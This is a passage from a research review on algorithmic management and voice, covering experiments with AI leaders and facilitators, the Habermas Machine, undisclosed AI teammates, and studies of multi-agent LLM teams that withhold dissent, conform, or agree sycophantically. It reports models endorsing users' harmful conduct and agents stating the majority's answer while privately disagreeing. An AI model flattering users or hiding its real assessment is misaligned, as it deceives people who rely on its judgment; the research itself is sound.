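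### Speaking up to an algorithmic leader

*Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders* reports three experiments at Zhejiang University in China, in which Wang, Sun and colleagues found that people were more willing to speak up to an AI leader than to a human one. Online participants imagined working under either a human boss or an AI system called Leaoid, which had great power over their tasks, appraisals and pay. In one story, a factory worker thinks the leader's work process is unclear and slows everyone down. The leader has just asked whether employees are dissatisfied with anything, and the worker must decide whether to mention the problem. Participants rated their willingness to speak up on a scale from 1 to 9.

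| Story | Participants | Human leader | Algorithmic leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, driving and sales jobs | 186 | 6.70 | 7.13 |
| Unequal workloads in a team | 99 | 6.26 | 7.15 |
| Quarrels in a team | 99 | 6.63 | 6.96 |
| An investment plan that pays off too slowly | 453 | 6.96 | 7.26 |

Participants were more willing to speak to the algorithm in every story, although the difference for quarrels could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that people doubt whether software can do anything about colleagues who don't get along. The cook's objection to the Friday schedule is more like the story about workloads, where the difference was largest.

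Part of the gap in the factory story may come from how the researchers described the two leaders. Leaoid had "high capabilities" in reasoning and conversation, while the human leader had only three years of experience. The gap was smaller in the investment story, where both leaders had the same skills. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random participant with the algorithmic leader would be more willing to speak than one with the human leader about 58% of the time.

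Wang and colleagues trace the effect mainly to psychological safety. Participants may have worried less about seeming like troublemakers because software can't take offense. In the investment story, they rated the algorithm as fairer and safer to talk to. After adjustment for factors such as trust in AI, the algorithm raised willingness to speak by about 0.17 points. About 0.11 of this came through safety alone, and 0.05 came through fairness, which made people feel safer. This analysis is weaker than it looks because the safety measure included whether participants could express their true thoughts to the leader, which is very close to whether they would speak up.

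The stories also left out the other reason for silence, the belief that speaking is useless. Nobody in them had seen Leaoid ignore a suggestion or had lost anything because of its decisions. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) suggests that such experiences matter. In its experiment, 1,157 participants played an online puzzle game, after which an AI manager supposedly chose the best player for a bonus, though the choice was random. People who were passed over rated the manager as less fair than they had before the game, while the winners' opinion of it rose. Employees who at first consider an AI manager fair may therefore change their minds after a few decisions go against them. But the experiment didn't measure willingness to speak, and it didn't include a human manager, whose ratings might have changed just as much.

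Wang and colleagues note that other studies found lower psychological safety under AI leaders, and they suggest that employees in those studies only received orders. Their result therefore applies to software that asks for objections, and is no reason to think that the cook will volunteer one to an app that only issues the schedule.

### Helping colleagues when software keeps score

Coworkers also share information with each other, as when a cashier warns the stockroom worker about Monday's line of customers. Armin Granulo, Sara Caprioli, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni studied whether algorithmic management affects this kind of help and summarize the results in *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024).

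Researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker, then asked the workers for advice to help others write good slogans. Workers managed by the algorithm gave about 20 percent less advice, and their advice was worse. The slogans themselves were about equally good, so a company that measured only output would not have noticed the loss.

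Adding a human manager didn't solve the problem. In another study, participants read about a manager who either evaluated workers or planned their schedules, alone or with an algorithm. Using the algorithm for evaluation reduced people's motivation to help others, but the study found no such decrease for scheduling. A further study that directly tested human involvement also found that the harm persisted. On this evidence, a restaurant could let software write the rota without making its staff less helpful, but using it to rank them on a leaderboard would be riskier.

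The 20 percent figure may be too high for coworkers who see each other regularly, because the slogan writers were strangers working online. The researchers also surveyed transport and logistics workers and found that those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help colleagues, but that regular social contact protected against this effect. This was only a survey, though, and workplaces where people talk a lot may differ in other ways that could explain the result.

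These results show people keeping useful knowledge to themselves. They don't show that algorithmic evaluation suppresses disagreement, because giving advice isn't the same as objecting. Together with the Zhejiang result, they raise the possibility that a company could hear more from each employee while employees tell one another less, but neither team measured both.

### A facilitator that brings out facts

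Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested AI-run meetings in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, using a hidden profile and 1,475 online participants. Groups of five had ten minutes to decide by chat which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. With each good fact counted as plus one and each bad fact as minus one, Eldoron scored 6 overall, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on each member's own sheet, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

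Some groups had no help, and others saw one message at the start encouraging them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, whose job was to hear from everyone and keep track of the pros and cons. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. The AI posted a message every 90 seconds.

| Help with the discussion | Every member contributed a new fact | Facts raised favored Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
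|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups helped by the AI brought up 2.9 more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups with no help. They also brought up more than groups that had the message or a human facilitator. Members put more facts into their messages rather than sending more of them, probably because the AI kept calling on people who had said little. It addressed a member by name in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators. Participants rated it better than the human facilitators at drawing out information but also more distracting, and one felt that it had "singled me out".

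None of this helped groups with the AI make better decisions than groups left alone. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Of the 70 groups with an AI facilitator, about 44 had raised enough facts to put Eldoron ahead, but only 16 chose it. At least 28 groups therefore picked another city even though the facts they had raised favored Eldoron.

This helps separate the explanations for why groups fail at hidden profiles. Forgetting can't account for much here, because members could see their sheets throughout the discussion. The AI partly fixed the failure to share, so the remaining explanation is that members tend to discount facts that contradict their first impression. In a statistical model of the groups' choices, Myloria's score counted for nearly twice as much as Eldoron's, and everyone had read a sheet that favored Myloria before the AI asked its first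 question.

No group in the experiment started with all the facts, so nobody knows how many well-informed people would have chosen Eldoron. Some groups may have reasonably decided that one drawback mattered more than two advantages. The researchers also kept the AI from recommending a city. GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model would probably keep a better tally, but that would have helped the 28 groups only if they had paid attention to it.

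### Statements that a divided group can endorse

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, is designed to help people reach agreement rather than a correct answer. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

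Groups of about five people, who never talked to one another, considered questions such as whether Britain should lower its voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafted many candidate group statements from these paragraphs, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the winning drafts to the group. Members ranked these drafts, wrote private criticisms of the one that ranked highest, and then ranked a set of revised statements.

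The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a generous bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Participants in other groups preferred the revised statement to the first about two-thirds of the time, so their criticisms seem to have improved it.

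There is decent evidence that the statements keep minority views. Outside judges saw no difference between the machine and human mediators in whether they included the minority view. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, restates the finding that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the machine tended to give the minority more than its share.

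The counting rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three of a store's five employees want Monday deliveries and two want Thursday. The machine drafts a plain statement for Monday, one for Monday that mentions the minority's point that the cold room is full, and one for Thursday. If all three Monday supporters prefer the plain version, it beats each of the others by three votes to two, and the record leaves out the cold room. If just one of them prefers the version that mentions the cold room, and the two Thursday supporters rank that version second, it wins instead.

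A rule based only on the least satisfied member's ranking would protect it better. That rule would choose the version with the cold room in both cases, because nobody ranks that version last. According to the follow-up paper, designers can adjust the rule to amplify minority voices, and an earlier version of the system tried one that considered only the most dissenting participant. This supports Palomo Hernández's criticism, summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that the choice of target, training data and counting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. In a company, whoever buys the software would presumably make that choice.

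A minority view can also stay in the text while fewer people hold it. After using the machine, groups were less divided and support for the majority position had grown. These changes aren't necessarily a fault. People may have found the other side's reasons convincing, and the researchers found no sign that bias in the AI caused the shifts. But an owner who reads only the final statement can't see whether the group started out split, which was the warning sign in the example of the three judges.

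Volpe, another critic whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites, argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that deliberation should aim at consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. An alternative is to show the disagreement itself. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the machine with Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements and software groups the voters by how they voted. A manager could use such groupings to see who disagrees and about what.

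The machine's designers acknowledge some of these problems in Tessler and Evans's paper. They write that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, and that in large groups the search for endorsement could produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. Still, if a minority point had an 80 percent chance of surviving each of the three rounds, it would reach the final statement only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

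The larger gap for workplaces is that these experiments didn't test whether groups became better informed. Questions about the voting age have no correct answer, and the designers deliberately left aside the quality of people's evidence. A fact that only a stockroom worker knows would enter the system as part of one person's opinion. Because members never talk directly, the others would learn it only if it got into a group statement. Testing the system on a hidden-profile task, in which members must pool facts they hold separately to find the best answer, would show how often that happens.

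### Teammates nobody recognized as AI

In the experiments described so far, people knew when they were dealing with software, but Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put AI agents into some teams of three without telling the human members. The 905 participants worked on a survival exercise, an ethical dilemma about self-driving cars, or a movie plot. They did the task alone, discussed it in a ten-minute text chat, and then did it alone again. Some teams were entirely human, and others had one or two AI members. The AI members were instructed to be either supportive, by encouraging people and building consensus, or contrarian, by questioning assumptions and challenging the emerging view.

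Participants could hardly tell AI teammates from human ones. They correctly identified AI teammates 31 percent of the time and mistook human teammates for AI 28 percent of the time. People in the earlier studies could dismiss the AI devil's advocate's objections as a machine's, but most people who worked with the contrarian agent had no clear reason to doubt that a colleague really disagreed with them.

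Psychological safety was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in teams with one contrarian AI than in all-human teams. Raters who didn't know which teams included an AI also scored the quality of discussion about 0.9 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised the quality of discussion by 0.6 standard deviations and made no reliable difference to safety. The contrarian agents used more negative and moralizing language, but wording explained little of the drop in safety, so a politer contrarian might lower safety almost as much.

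Yet in the survival exercise, the only one of the three tasks with an expert answer, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved almost 0.9 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams, even though their discussions felt less safe and got lower ratings. The rating scale may explain some of this contrast, since it gave points for bringing ideas together, which is harder when someone keeps objecting.

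The gain may have come from the agents' greater knowledge of surviving in the cold rather than from disagreement, because people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human teams, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Other combinations produced no reliable improvement, and there was none on the ethical dilemma or the movie plot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test an AI that disagreed without adding knowledge.

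### What workers expect from people and from AI

Agreeable software could also change how people react to one another, though the evidence so far is opinion. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 others. One interviewee predicted that people may come to expect human colleagues to be as frictionless as AI tools, so that "ordinary disagreement may be experienced as rudeness". Neither the survey nor any experiment described here tested this prediction.

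The survey gives little evidence that these workers have stopped valuing disagreement. It covered 75 qualities, which 732 respondents rated for a human co-worker and 802 rated for an AI, though each person rated only some of them. Managing conflict belonged to a group of qualities that had a higher priority for human co-workers than for AI. The respondents who rated AI were divided over whether it should manage conflict at all. One thought that neither side in a dispute should trust an AI to have their interests at heart.

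Respondents did want AI to disagree with them. They gave resistance to flattery a higher priority for AI than for people, and one wrote, "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" Some also objected to AI that builds consensus, because sometimes one side is wrong. These are stated preferences, and people who ask for a critical assistant may still choose one that agrees with them. The responses also come from a single technology company, where about one in ten of the people invited responded.

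### Months of work and decisions that matter

The longest group discussions in these experiments lasted about an hour, which is too short for people to learn whether speaking up does any good. A cook who tells the software about the delivery on Friday will find out by the weekend whether the schedule changed, and may not bother next time if it didn't. Wang and colleagues measured what people would do the first time, but how an AI manager has responded in the past could easily matter more after people have spoken up many times.

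The decisions also had few consequences, and nobody lost a shift, a promotion or a friend by objecting. The slogan experiment came closest to real work because a company had a use for the slogans, but the workers had no lasting job to protect. Groups in the other experiments broke up after the session, so researchers couldn't observe whether grudges or a habit of silence developed.

A better test would take a company with many similar branches, introduce an AI scheduler in a random half of them, keep human schedulers in the rest, and follow both groups for at least a year. Researchers would need to record facts that individual employees knew and check whether those facts reached the schedule in time. They could also have the software ask for objections in only some of the AI branches, because the Zhejiang result may depend on people being asked.

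Such a trial would have to be large. If one weekly schedule in 50 contains a costly mistake that only an employee can spot, each branch will have about one such mistake a year. With ten branches in each group, the researchers would have only about ten mistakes per group to compare, and even a substantial difference in how many were caught could be luck. With 100 branches in each group, they could tell whether the AI scheduler caught half as many. Until a company runs such a trial, the experiments can show how people respond to an AI in a single session, but not what a business loses by keeping one in place.

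## Experiments with teams of AI agents

An AI manager can delegate to other AI agents instead of to people. The store's system might use one agent to compare the carrier's prices, a second to watch the cold-room temperatures, a third to follow the returns desk, and a fourth to collect their recommendations and pick the delivery day. (AI agents have already run a real shop in Anthropic's Project Vend, which the next section describes.) If the first agent recommends Monday and no employee takes part, only another agent can object, as the stockroom worker did, that the cold room is full.

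### Why models agree too easily

Sycophancy is one reason to doubt that it will. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60. When users described harmful conduct, such as deceiving someone, the models endorsed it 47 percent of the time, according to a Stanford summary (2026).

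The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers. After that, people choose between pairs of its answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this last stage makes a model more sycophantic. In the paper's idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time, and agreeing answers earn one point more than corrections. Training at a strength of 1 raises that rate to about 40 percent, and doubling the strength raises it to about 65 percent.

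Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement by having them score answers to questions in which the user suggested something false. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake.

But training for approval may only add to sycophancy that models already have. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

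*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two habits that are both called sycophancy, deferring to a claim that comes with the question and dropping an answer when a user objects. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answer when a user replied, "I don't think that's right," but models with further training dropped it more often. If the user also named another answer, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. An agent that treats its teammates' messages like a user's might therefore give way however good its own evidence was. This is an inference, since the models were small and the objections came from a simulated user.

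### Facts that agents leave unsaid

An agent that never gives way can still fail its team by not sharing what it knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for AI agents. In one, four agents must decide where to evacuate a town's residents. All four know that one destination has hotels ready, that another has volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the third, North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the hotels, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason to avoid the tunnel to the volunteers. No agent can rule out either route alone, and the agents don't know that their information differs.

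Across 15 models, teams whose agents each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts. The best team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67 percent. A model's skill at solving the tasks alone didn't reliably predict how well a team of its copies would do.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause by changing how teams of four GPT-4.1 agents worked on three of the tasks.

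| Change to the team | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| An extra agent summarized what had come out in each round | 10% |
| Agents learned that their information might differ | 37% |
| Agents received an instruction to share everything | 47% |
| One of the four received an instruction to dissent | 49% |
| Two of the four received that instruction | 34% |
| Every agent had to disclose all its facts at the start | 97% |

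The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them, but they failed to consider that a colleague might know something they didn't, and to ask. They agreed on the option that the shared facts favored before anyone disclosed the rest. A summary didn't help, because it could only repeat what an agent had already disclosed. A single dissenter doubled the success rate but achieved only about half as much as full disclosure, and adding a second dissenter made the team worse.

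Larger teams gained less from talking. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three and by less than one point in teams of seven, although teams of different sizes also had different tasks. In *SILO-BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline on computing problems with the data split among agents. The agents sent many messages, but no team of more than 50 solved any of the hardest problems.

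HiddenBench can't show how often such failures happen in practice. Most of its tasks were written by GPT-4.1 and chosen because GPT-4.1 agents solved them with all the information but failed with only part of it, so a large gap between the two conditions was likely from the start. The models tested are also at least a generation old. In the conference version, Li and colleagues report that much of the gap closes when each agent has to bring up new facts and challenge the team's leading guess.

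### How much withholding a team can stand

When two of the three judges hid half their disagreements, the group lost three-quarters of its advantage over a single judge. Those judges voted only once, but *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when agents talk for several rounds and can change their minds.

Their model has two possible answers, one of them right. Every agent has a private answer and a public one, and the others see only the public one. In each round, an agent looks at what the others last said. If the majority agrees with its private answer, it states that answer. If not, one of two things happens:

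- With probability c, the withholding rate, the agent states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately too with probability a, the internalization rate.
- Otherwise it states its own answer and may reconsider. The chance of this grows with the share of opposing statements and reaches ρ when everyone else disagrees. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r.

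Of the agents that reconsider, a share r ends up right and a share 1 − r ends up wrong. The difference is 2r − 1, so the net correction rate is γ = ρ(2r − 1). A small minority with the right answer grows if the withholding rate is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5, ρ is 1 and r is 0.8, then γ is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If 100 agents have the right answer and everyone else in a very large population is wrong, each of the 100 meets only agents who disagree.

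| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the right answer | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold it and adopt the wrong one | −15 | −35 |
| State it, reconsider and end up wrong | −14 | −6 |
| Others who reconsider because of them and end up right | +56 | +24 |
| Agents with the right answer one round later | 127 | 83 |

The minority multiplies by 1.27 each round when agents withhold 30 percent of the time, and by 0.83 when they withhold 70 percent of the time. (These factors treat persuasion as immediate. In the full model, agents respond to what others said a round earlier, which brings the factors to about 1.18 and 0.87 and leaves the threshold where it was.)

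The formula also implies that silence does lasting damage only if agents internalize the answers they state for show. If they never do, a is zero, c* is 1, and a correct minority can grow even if its members rarely speak. If agents that reconsider are right no more than half the time, open dissent can't rescue the team. Above the threshold, the result depends on how many agents started with the right answer, which in a hidden profile is usually very few.

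### Testing the threshold

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on teams of five agents that had to choose between two job candidates by counting the good findings about each. Every agent received a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also had private notes with one more finding for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger, so it preferred the weaker candidate, four to three. When all five agents were typical, the team's combined findings favored the stronger candidate, eleven to eight. In other teams, up to three agents had enough extra findings to choose correctly on their own.

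The agents first answered independently. Then, in each of three rounds, they published a recommendation and could disclose one of their notes. In a separate query, the researchers also asked each agent for its answer and told it that nobody on the panel would see the reply. They used these private answers to estimate the model's rates for nine language models.

Some teams received an honesty instruction stating that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Others were told that contradicting the group would have negative consequences and that their evaluation would depend partly on cohesion. Agents withheld least under the first instruction and most under the second. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its own threshold, the less it gained from discussion compared with a vote on its first answers. A company that tells its agents to be good team players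 could therefore be paying for discussions that achieve very little.

In another experiment on four of the models, the researchers overwrote the agents' public answers. When they substituted the majority's answer, nearly all the gain from discussion disappeared, which is good evidence that withholding dissent causes the loss. When they substituted each agent's private answer, only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion than before. The other three already gave much the same answers in public as in private, so they had been withholding little dissent.

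Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In all six models that the researchers compared, teams gained less from discussion with this reasoning on than with it off (or, in one case, set to low). With reasoning on, agents corrected fewer mistakes, and their private answers followed the majority at least as often. Reasoning had no consistent effect on withholding.

Reasoning models also tended to disclose notes that supported their own recommendation and withhold notes that pointed to the right one, much as students in hidden-profile experiments use a meeting to argue for their favorite. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, disclosed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, even though it used that evidence less well. A team's accuracy is roughly the chance that its members share enough evidence multiplied by the chance that they then answer correctly.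 To use invented numbers, a team with a 30 percent chance of sharing enough evidence and a 90 percent chance of then answering correctly is right 27 percent of the time, while a team with a 60 percent chance of each is right 36 percent of the time.

### Where the threshold explains less

The pattern held on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on MuSiQue, a test in which agents must combine facts from several documents. On MuSiQue, agents that met disagreement moved away from the right answer more often than toward it. That makes γ negative and puts the threshold at zero, so the model predicts that no team will recover from a wrong start, but some did. Mansuri and colleagues point out that the answers were free text, so the wrong ones were scattered rather than concentrated on one answer, and that documents stayed visible after an agent disclosed them.

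The second reason points to a larger gap in the model. On the other tests too, teams recovered from a wrong majority more often than the model predicts, and they did so when hidden facts came out. The model tracks only the answer each agent holds. It doesn't account for new facts, such as the cold room being full, which may persuade every agent at once, however few were right before.

The estimates also don't show that dissent causes agents to change their minds. The researchers assumed in their model that agents reconsider more as opposition grows, but they could confirm this in only a minority of the cases they checked. In their data, γ measures how answers changed while agents disagreed, whatever the cause.

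"Withholding" scores also need careful reading, because an agent that honestly changed its mind can get the same score as one that hid its view. The measure counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately preferring the other one, even if a colleague's evidence had just persuaded it. Most of the reasoning models' withholding rounds look like cases of persuasion, since both the visible evidence and the agent's new private answer favored the majority.

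A private answer is also just what the model produces when told that its answer will be private. It may not be a belief, and a different prompt might produce a different answer. The estimates of a, ρ and r changed when the researchers asked for both answers in one reply, although c changed less. The same caution applies to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), which describes groups in which most agents privately disagree but publicly conform. It reports conformity rates of 64 to 94 percent across eight models.

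The teams in the hiring experiment were also simple. Each consisted of copies of a single model, which exchanged recommendations and notes but did not argue. A company that mixes models or lets its agents explain themselves may get different rates, and would have to measure them.

### Large groups that get stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied conformity in larger groups, typically of 50 agents. Each agent supported one of two positions. At every step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents' positions and chose again, without hearing any arguments or remembering its own earlier choice. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions, most of them political.

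Nearly all the results fit one formula. Let m be the share of agents that support the first position minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent picks the first is

½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and h measures its own leaning. With β at 2 and h at 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first position 69 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the others support the second, it picks the first only 8 percent of the time. A group that starts there settles with about 94 percent of its agents on the side they lean against. It would find its way back if h were above 0.27.

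With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the pairs could get stuck like this, compared with about 60 percent for a small Gemini model and 30 percent for a small GPT-5 model. Other pairs never got stuck. For example, Gemma agents always returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, no matter how many of them started out favoring fossil fuels.

A group can also stay stuck on a view after its cause is gone. When the researchers added agents that never changed position and later removed them, in some cases the rest didn't return to their earlier view. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that for some pairs, fewer than 10 percent of the group would need to be such agents, though their illustrated example used 35 alongside 50 ordinary agents. In a company, one faulty agent that kept recommending Monday might leave the others recommending it after somebody had repaired the fault, and testing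 each agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

These groups had less information than most working agents would. Most of the questions had no right answer, and all agents knew about them was what others supported. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave two or three agents arguments to read and a record of the discussion. On 50 opinion questions, between 92 and 97 percent of the agents' final choices were the same as their first ones.

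The instructions did change how agreeable the agents sounded. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of their replies, depending on the team, while those told to be hostile did so in 10 to 19 percent. An owner who reads a transcript full of objections therefore can't assume that any agent reconsidered. Standing firm is fine on matters of opinion, but a company that pays for a debate about delivery days presumably wants the arguments to affect the outcome.

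### When a vote does as well

If agents hide their dissent or argue without effect, a company might skip the discussion and just count their votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy for two small models, with two rounds of debate.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
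|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote without debating | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents debate directly, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents debate through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting did best, and more rounds of debate generally didn't help. The setup in the last row is closest to an AI manager, because a central agent collected the others' answers and wrote the new answer. This setup did worse than a single agent working alone. With Qwen, though, almost all of the loss came from arithmetic and school mathematics, and the central agent slightly beat the vote on medical questions.

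Choi and colleagues explain the result by treating an agent's belief much like a bag of balls. Suppose the bag holds three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60 percent of the time. It hears five answers, each with the same 60 percent chance of being right, and adds a matching ball for each. On average it adds three right and two wrong, so six of its ten balls are right, which is still 60 percent. A particular team may drift either way, but debate doesn't improve beliefs on average. Voting improves accuracy because independent errors cancel out, as they did for the three judges.

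This argument assumes that agents count one another's answers without judging the reasons or learning new facts. Where they can do either, debate can help. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways for debating agents to reach a decision and found that voting improved results by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks, while seeking consensus improved them by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because the answers it corrected were largely offset by those it made wrong.

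Voting doesn't help in a hidden profile, because the agents would all choose Monday, just as the store's employees did. A company could reasonably let its agents vote when they all see the same data, as the judges did with the invoice, but when each agent sees something different, the company needs them to share what they see before they vote.

### Applying the results to people

People and GPT-4.1 agents showed a similar pattern on the three HiddenBench tasks that both attempted. Discussion raised accuracy from 13 to 39 percent in human groups and from 1 to 23 percent in teams of agents. Both groups still scored well below individuals who had all the facts (60 percent for people and 73 percent for agents).

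Requiring members to share everything they know may work much better in a team of AI agents than in a team of employees, who must also be willing to give up their first choice. When the agents had to disclose everything, nearly all of them dropped their wrong first answers. People who had already chosen a candidate and then read all the facts switched to the best one only about a quarter of the time.

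Agents and employees also stay silent for different reasons. An agent has no job to lose, and one sentence in its instructions can change how often it stays silent. A cook who has seen a colleague lose shifts after complaining will need more than a sentence of encouragement to speak up. Employees also remember whether their last objection did any good, while the agents in these experiments started fresh each time. The threshold of 0.55 comes from illustrative values of a, ρ and r, which nobody has measured in a workplace.

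A company could still use this method by asking employees privately what they think before and after a meeting, then comparing their answers with what they say in front of the manager. The comparison would be useful only if employees trusted that their answers would stay private, and they may not if software already monitors their messages.

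## Workplaces managed by algorithms: surveys, interviews and case reports

Studies of real workplaces can capture what workers have learned about whether complaining does any good. A courier who has delivered food for an app for two years knows this from experience, but the experiments in the previous two sections were too short to teach it to anyone. The workplace studies lack the experiments' controls, though. Nobody assigned these workers at random to an app or a human supervisor, so the studies can't show how much more or less they would have said under the other.

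### How widespread the tools are

The broadest figures come from the survey behind the OECD's list of fifteen tasks. It covered more than 6,000 firms in six countries, and the OECD published the results in 2025. About 90 percent of the American firms used at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, compared with 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan.

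These percentages don't show how much authority the software has. A shop that uses software only to log working hours counts the same as a delivery platform whose software assigns every job and sets the pay. The OECD surveyed managers, not the people they manage. The managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but some worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the results or that the tools' logic was hard to follow. A supervisor who can't follow the logic of a schedule will have trouble judging a cook's objection to it.

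Much of the research on how workers respond comes from delivery platforms, where software does nearly all of a manager's job. A restaurant that uses software only for the rota may have milder problems.

### Couriers who stop reporting problems

Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Tensions in algorithmic HRM*, interviewed 32 food couriers who worked for at least one of three large platforms. Twenty-two worked in Ireland, five in Britain and five in the Netherlands. The researchers recruited many of the 32 by approaching couriers in the street. On these platforms, software assigns orders, ratings come from customers and restaurants, and automatic messages answer most complaints.

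One courier described reporting a restaurant for a long wait. The app notified the restaurant of the report while the courier was still there, and nothing else changed. A report like that risks a quarrel with the staff and gains the courier nothing. Another courier said, "At first, I used to complain all the time. Now I don't bother."

Duggan and colleagues call this "enforced silence", meaning silence that comes from how an organization has built its system rather than from a worker's decision to hold back. These couriers spoke up at first, but they found that nobody with the power to change anything was listening, and some gave up.

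Fear was more prominent in the 41 interviews that Erbil and Özbilgin report in *Silenced by design* (2026). They spoke to 24 food and grocery couriers, 11 online freelancers and six taxi drivers in Turkey. One driver's platform had suspended him for two days for "suspicious activity" and never explained what it was. He said he would now never dare to complain about a low fee or question a customer's rating, because his family had no other income.

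Software is only part of the reason for such fear. Turkish law treats most couriers as self-employed, so they lack employment protection. Fewer than 14 percent of the country's workers belong to a union, and the government regularly suspends strikes. Erbil and Özbilgin argue that the platforms recruited people who were already used to keeping quiet and then reinforced the habit.

Some workers kept quiet because they didn't think they had anything to object to. When a 19-year-old courier's weekly income fell by 20 percent for the same hours, he took the algorithm to be objective and assumed that he must have been inefficient. If the platform had miscalculated his pay, he would not have reported the error, even if the company had asked him privately whether he disagreed with anything.

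These reasons need different remedies. A promise not to punish complaints might help the suspended driver, if he believed it, but would do little for couriers who have stopped expecting an answer. The young courier would first need to see how the platform had worked out his pay.

### What workers lose and what the firm loses

When no one acts on a complaint, the worker may suffer, the company may miss something it needed to know, or both. The table shows these two effects separately for four events that workers described.

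| What happened | Cost to the worker | What the platform may have missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
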